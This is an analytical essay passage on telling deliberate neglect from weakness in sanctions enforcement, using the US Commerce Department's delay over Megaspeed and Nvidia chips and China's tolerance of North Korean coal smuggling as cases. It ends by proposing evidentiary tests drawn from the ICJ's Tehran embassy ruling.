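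Trump offered another explanation on the day of the joint statement, suggesting that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Trump said that relations with China were very good and that he could see both the Treasury's and Commerce's points of view. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that Washington had also kept more than 100 other companies off the list, despite national security concerns, to avoid raising tensions. Since Commerce listed nobody for over a year, the delay looks more like a general policy than a favour to Megaspeed.

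These facts fit a deliberate delay for diplomatic reasons better than weakness, but they don't prove it. Trump was speculating about Lutnick's motives, and the other listings may have stalled for different reasons.

More serious accusations remain unproven. Two Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Commerce whether Nvidia had influenced the investigation and why BIS had paused its own part of it. NDTV Profit's *House Democrats Seek Records On Nvidia Sway Over Megaspeed Probe* relays reports that Nvidia's general counsel telephoned Kessler about the case and emailed the investigators, saying Kessler had given him permission. Democrats also plan to examine Cantor Fitzgerald, an investment firm that Lutnick led until 2025 and his sons now run. BIS says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and seek guidance. EconoTimes'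 *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Democrats' claims were still under review in late November.

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, either. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not believed it was doing so, but that recent press reports had raised more questions. The Korea Times reported after the hearing that the Justice Department was still investigating. If Megaspeed turns out not to have diverted any, Commerce's caution will look better, although its officials could not have known that when they were deciding.

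### China and the sanctions on North Korea

For 15 years, the United Nations monitored how China and other countries enforced sanctions on North Korea. In 2009 the Security Council created a Panel of Experts to investigate violations. The experts came from the Council's five permanent members, including China, and from a few other countries. They could ask any government to explain a suspicious ship or payment, and they described many of the replies in public reports.

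Coal exports provided some of the clearest evidence. The Council banned all North Korean coal exports in August 2017. In its March 2020 report, the panel cited one government's estimate that North Korea had still exported 3.7 million tonnes, worth about $370 million, between January and August 2019. North Korean ships transferred about 2.8 million tonnes of this coal at sea to Chinese barges, which delivered it to ports in Hangzhou Bay and sites along the Yangtze. If each barge carried 5,000 tonnes, they made about 560 deliveries in eight months, or more than two a day.

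Beijing usually answered that it enforced the resolutions strictly and had made economic sacrifices to do so. Chinese officials sometimes replied that the evidence in individual cases was inadequate. Weakness could explain part of the trade. Crews switched off the transponders that broadcast a ship's position, and some used false identities. Ningbo-Zhoushan, the largest port in the area, handles more than a billion tonnes of cargo a year, so the smuggled coal was well under 1% of the traffic that local officials had to watch.

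But China had shown that it could restrict the trade. Its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018, after the Council tightened sanctions. Customs figures miss smuggled goods, but a fall that large would hardly have been possible without an effective customs service. China's priorities then changed as its relations with North Korea improved, and in December 2019 China and Russia formally proposed easing the sanctions. The change in priorities gave China a political reason to relax enforcement, unrelated to its capacity.

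The United States also accused China of ignoring violations committed openly. In December 2020 Alex Wong, a State Department official responsible for North Korea, said that the United States had seen ships carry coal or other banned goods from North Korea to China 555 times in the past year, and that Chinese authorities had not stopped any of them. Wong's government had its own dispute with China, and his figure is hard to check. Still, China could have refuted the claim by naming one ship it had stopped.

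Unwillingness is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the coal trade. But the panel had much better evidence about the barges than about official decisions, and it could not establish whether leaders in Beijing had told the coast guard to ignore the barges or whether local officials were protecting the buyers.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate while China abstained, and the panel stopped work at the end of April, though the sanctions stayed in force. That October, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the reporting. Neither China nor Russia belongs to it, so China can more easily dismiss its findings as the work of American allies.

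The replacement also lacks the panel's UN mandate to question governments. Because a Chinese expert had helped draft the panel's reports, their criticisms of China were more credible. But his role also let China press for changes from inside the panel, and in 2011 China held up publication of a report. Co-enforcers who set up a similar body could make its mandate renew automatically unless both governments voted to end it, so that neither could close it alone after a critical report.

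### Who exposed the doubts

The doubts about Commerce came mostly from other Americans, and the doubts about China came mostly from outsiders.

| Source of exposure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rival agencies | Bessent criticised Commerce on television | Ministries mostly disagree in private |
| Legislators | Committees can demand records and testimony | The national legislature seldom challenges ministers in public |
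| Auditors and inspectors | Congressional auditors and inspectors general publish critical reports | State auditors publish some findings, and Communist Party investigators announce selected cases |
| Leaks | Officials speak anonymously to reporters | Some reach foreign newspapers, at great risk to the source |
| Outside monitors | Singapore and Malaysia are investigating parts of the same chip trade | The UN panel reported on sanctions until 2024 |

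Legislators mattered because they could press officials who preferred not to explain themselves. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and then withdrew. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was ready to compel him to testify. Scott also ordered Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro to preserve documents. A White House official then said Lutnick would attend a rescheduled hearing, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). On 2 December Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, urged the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate conflicts of interest involving Nvidia, according to the committee's *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration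 Conflicts* (2026).

How much pressure Congress applies depends partly on elections. Warren is due to become chair of the Banking Committee in January 2027, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, and Democrats will also control the House. That gives critics of the administration more power to demand documents. A president whose party controlled Congress might face fewer questions, although Scott's threat shows that a president's own party can ask them too.

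China has its own auditors and investigators, including Communist Party discipline inspectors who can detain ministers. But they answer to the leadership that would have decided to neglect enforcement, so they are more likely to expose a corrupt customs chief than a deliberate national policy. It is hard to imagine a Chinese minister going on television, as Bessent did, to ask why another ministry had not acted.

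Beijing could therefore learn a lot about American neglect from the news, while Washington would need intelligence or rights written into the agreement. But American critics would be less useful to Beijing in a case that harmed only China. In the Megaspeed case, they attacked the Commerce Department for being too soft on China, whereas China's foreign ministry called the American actions an abuse of export controls, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore cloud company Megaspeed*.

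### What would settle the question

Courts have held governments responsible for failing to act without direct proof of what their leaders intended. In 1980 the International Court of Justice ruled on Iran's failure to protect the American embassy in Tehran from the militants who had seized it. The judges found that Iranian officials knew their obligations, knew that the embassy had called for help, had the means to act, and did nothing. They also noted that Iran had protected embassies in similar cases, which made it hard for Iran to claim that it was too weak to do so in this one. Iranian authorities had come to the American embassy's aid when armed men attacked it eight months before the seizure, and they later protected the Soviet embassy from demonstrators.

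Co-enforcers could apply the same test to chips, treating neglect as deliberate if a government knew of a violation, could have acted, and did not, without a good reason that its officials had recorded at the time. A signed alert or a timed tip would prove that the government knew, and the agency's handling of similar cases would show what it could do. Whether the government had a good reason is hardest to establish, because it holds the records.

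For Megaspeed, a few documents might be enough to tell deliberate neglect from weakness. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company to the American Entity List by majority vote, but Commerce chairs it. The committee's records should show when anyone first proposed Megaspeed, who objected and whether Commerce delayed a vote. A written request from the Justice Department to wait would largely clear Commerce of shirking. A memorandum that gave trade talks with Beijing as the reason would show that the delay was deliberate. The correspondence between Nvidia, Kessler and the investigators would help show whether the company had any influence.

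In the North Korean coal case, the equivalent evidence would be the logs and orders of China's coast guard. If crews asked to board a barge and their superiors refused, the neglect was deliberate. If every patrol boat was busy elsewhere, weakness would be a more believable excuse. China has little reason to release such records now, so an agreement would have to require both governments to keep them and let the other side inspect a sample.

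Comparing how a government enforces different rules doesn't reveal deliberate neglect if the government neglects them all equally. A customs service that ignores minerals, drugs and chips alike looks weak, even if the government keeps it that way on purpose. The partner state would then have to watch whether the government spends money to improve the service and accepts offers of help.
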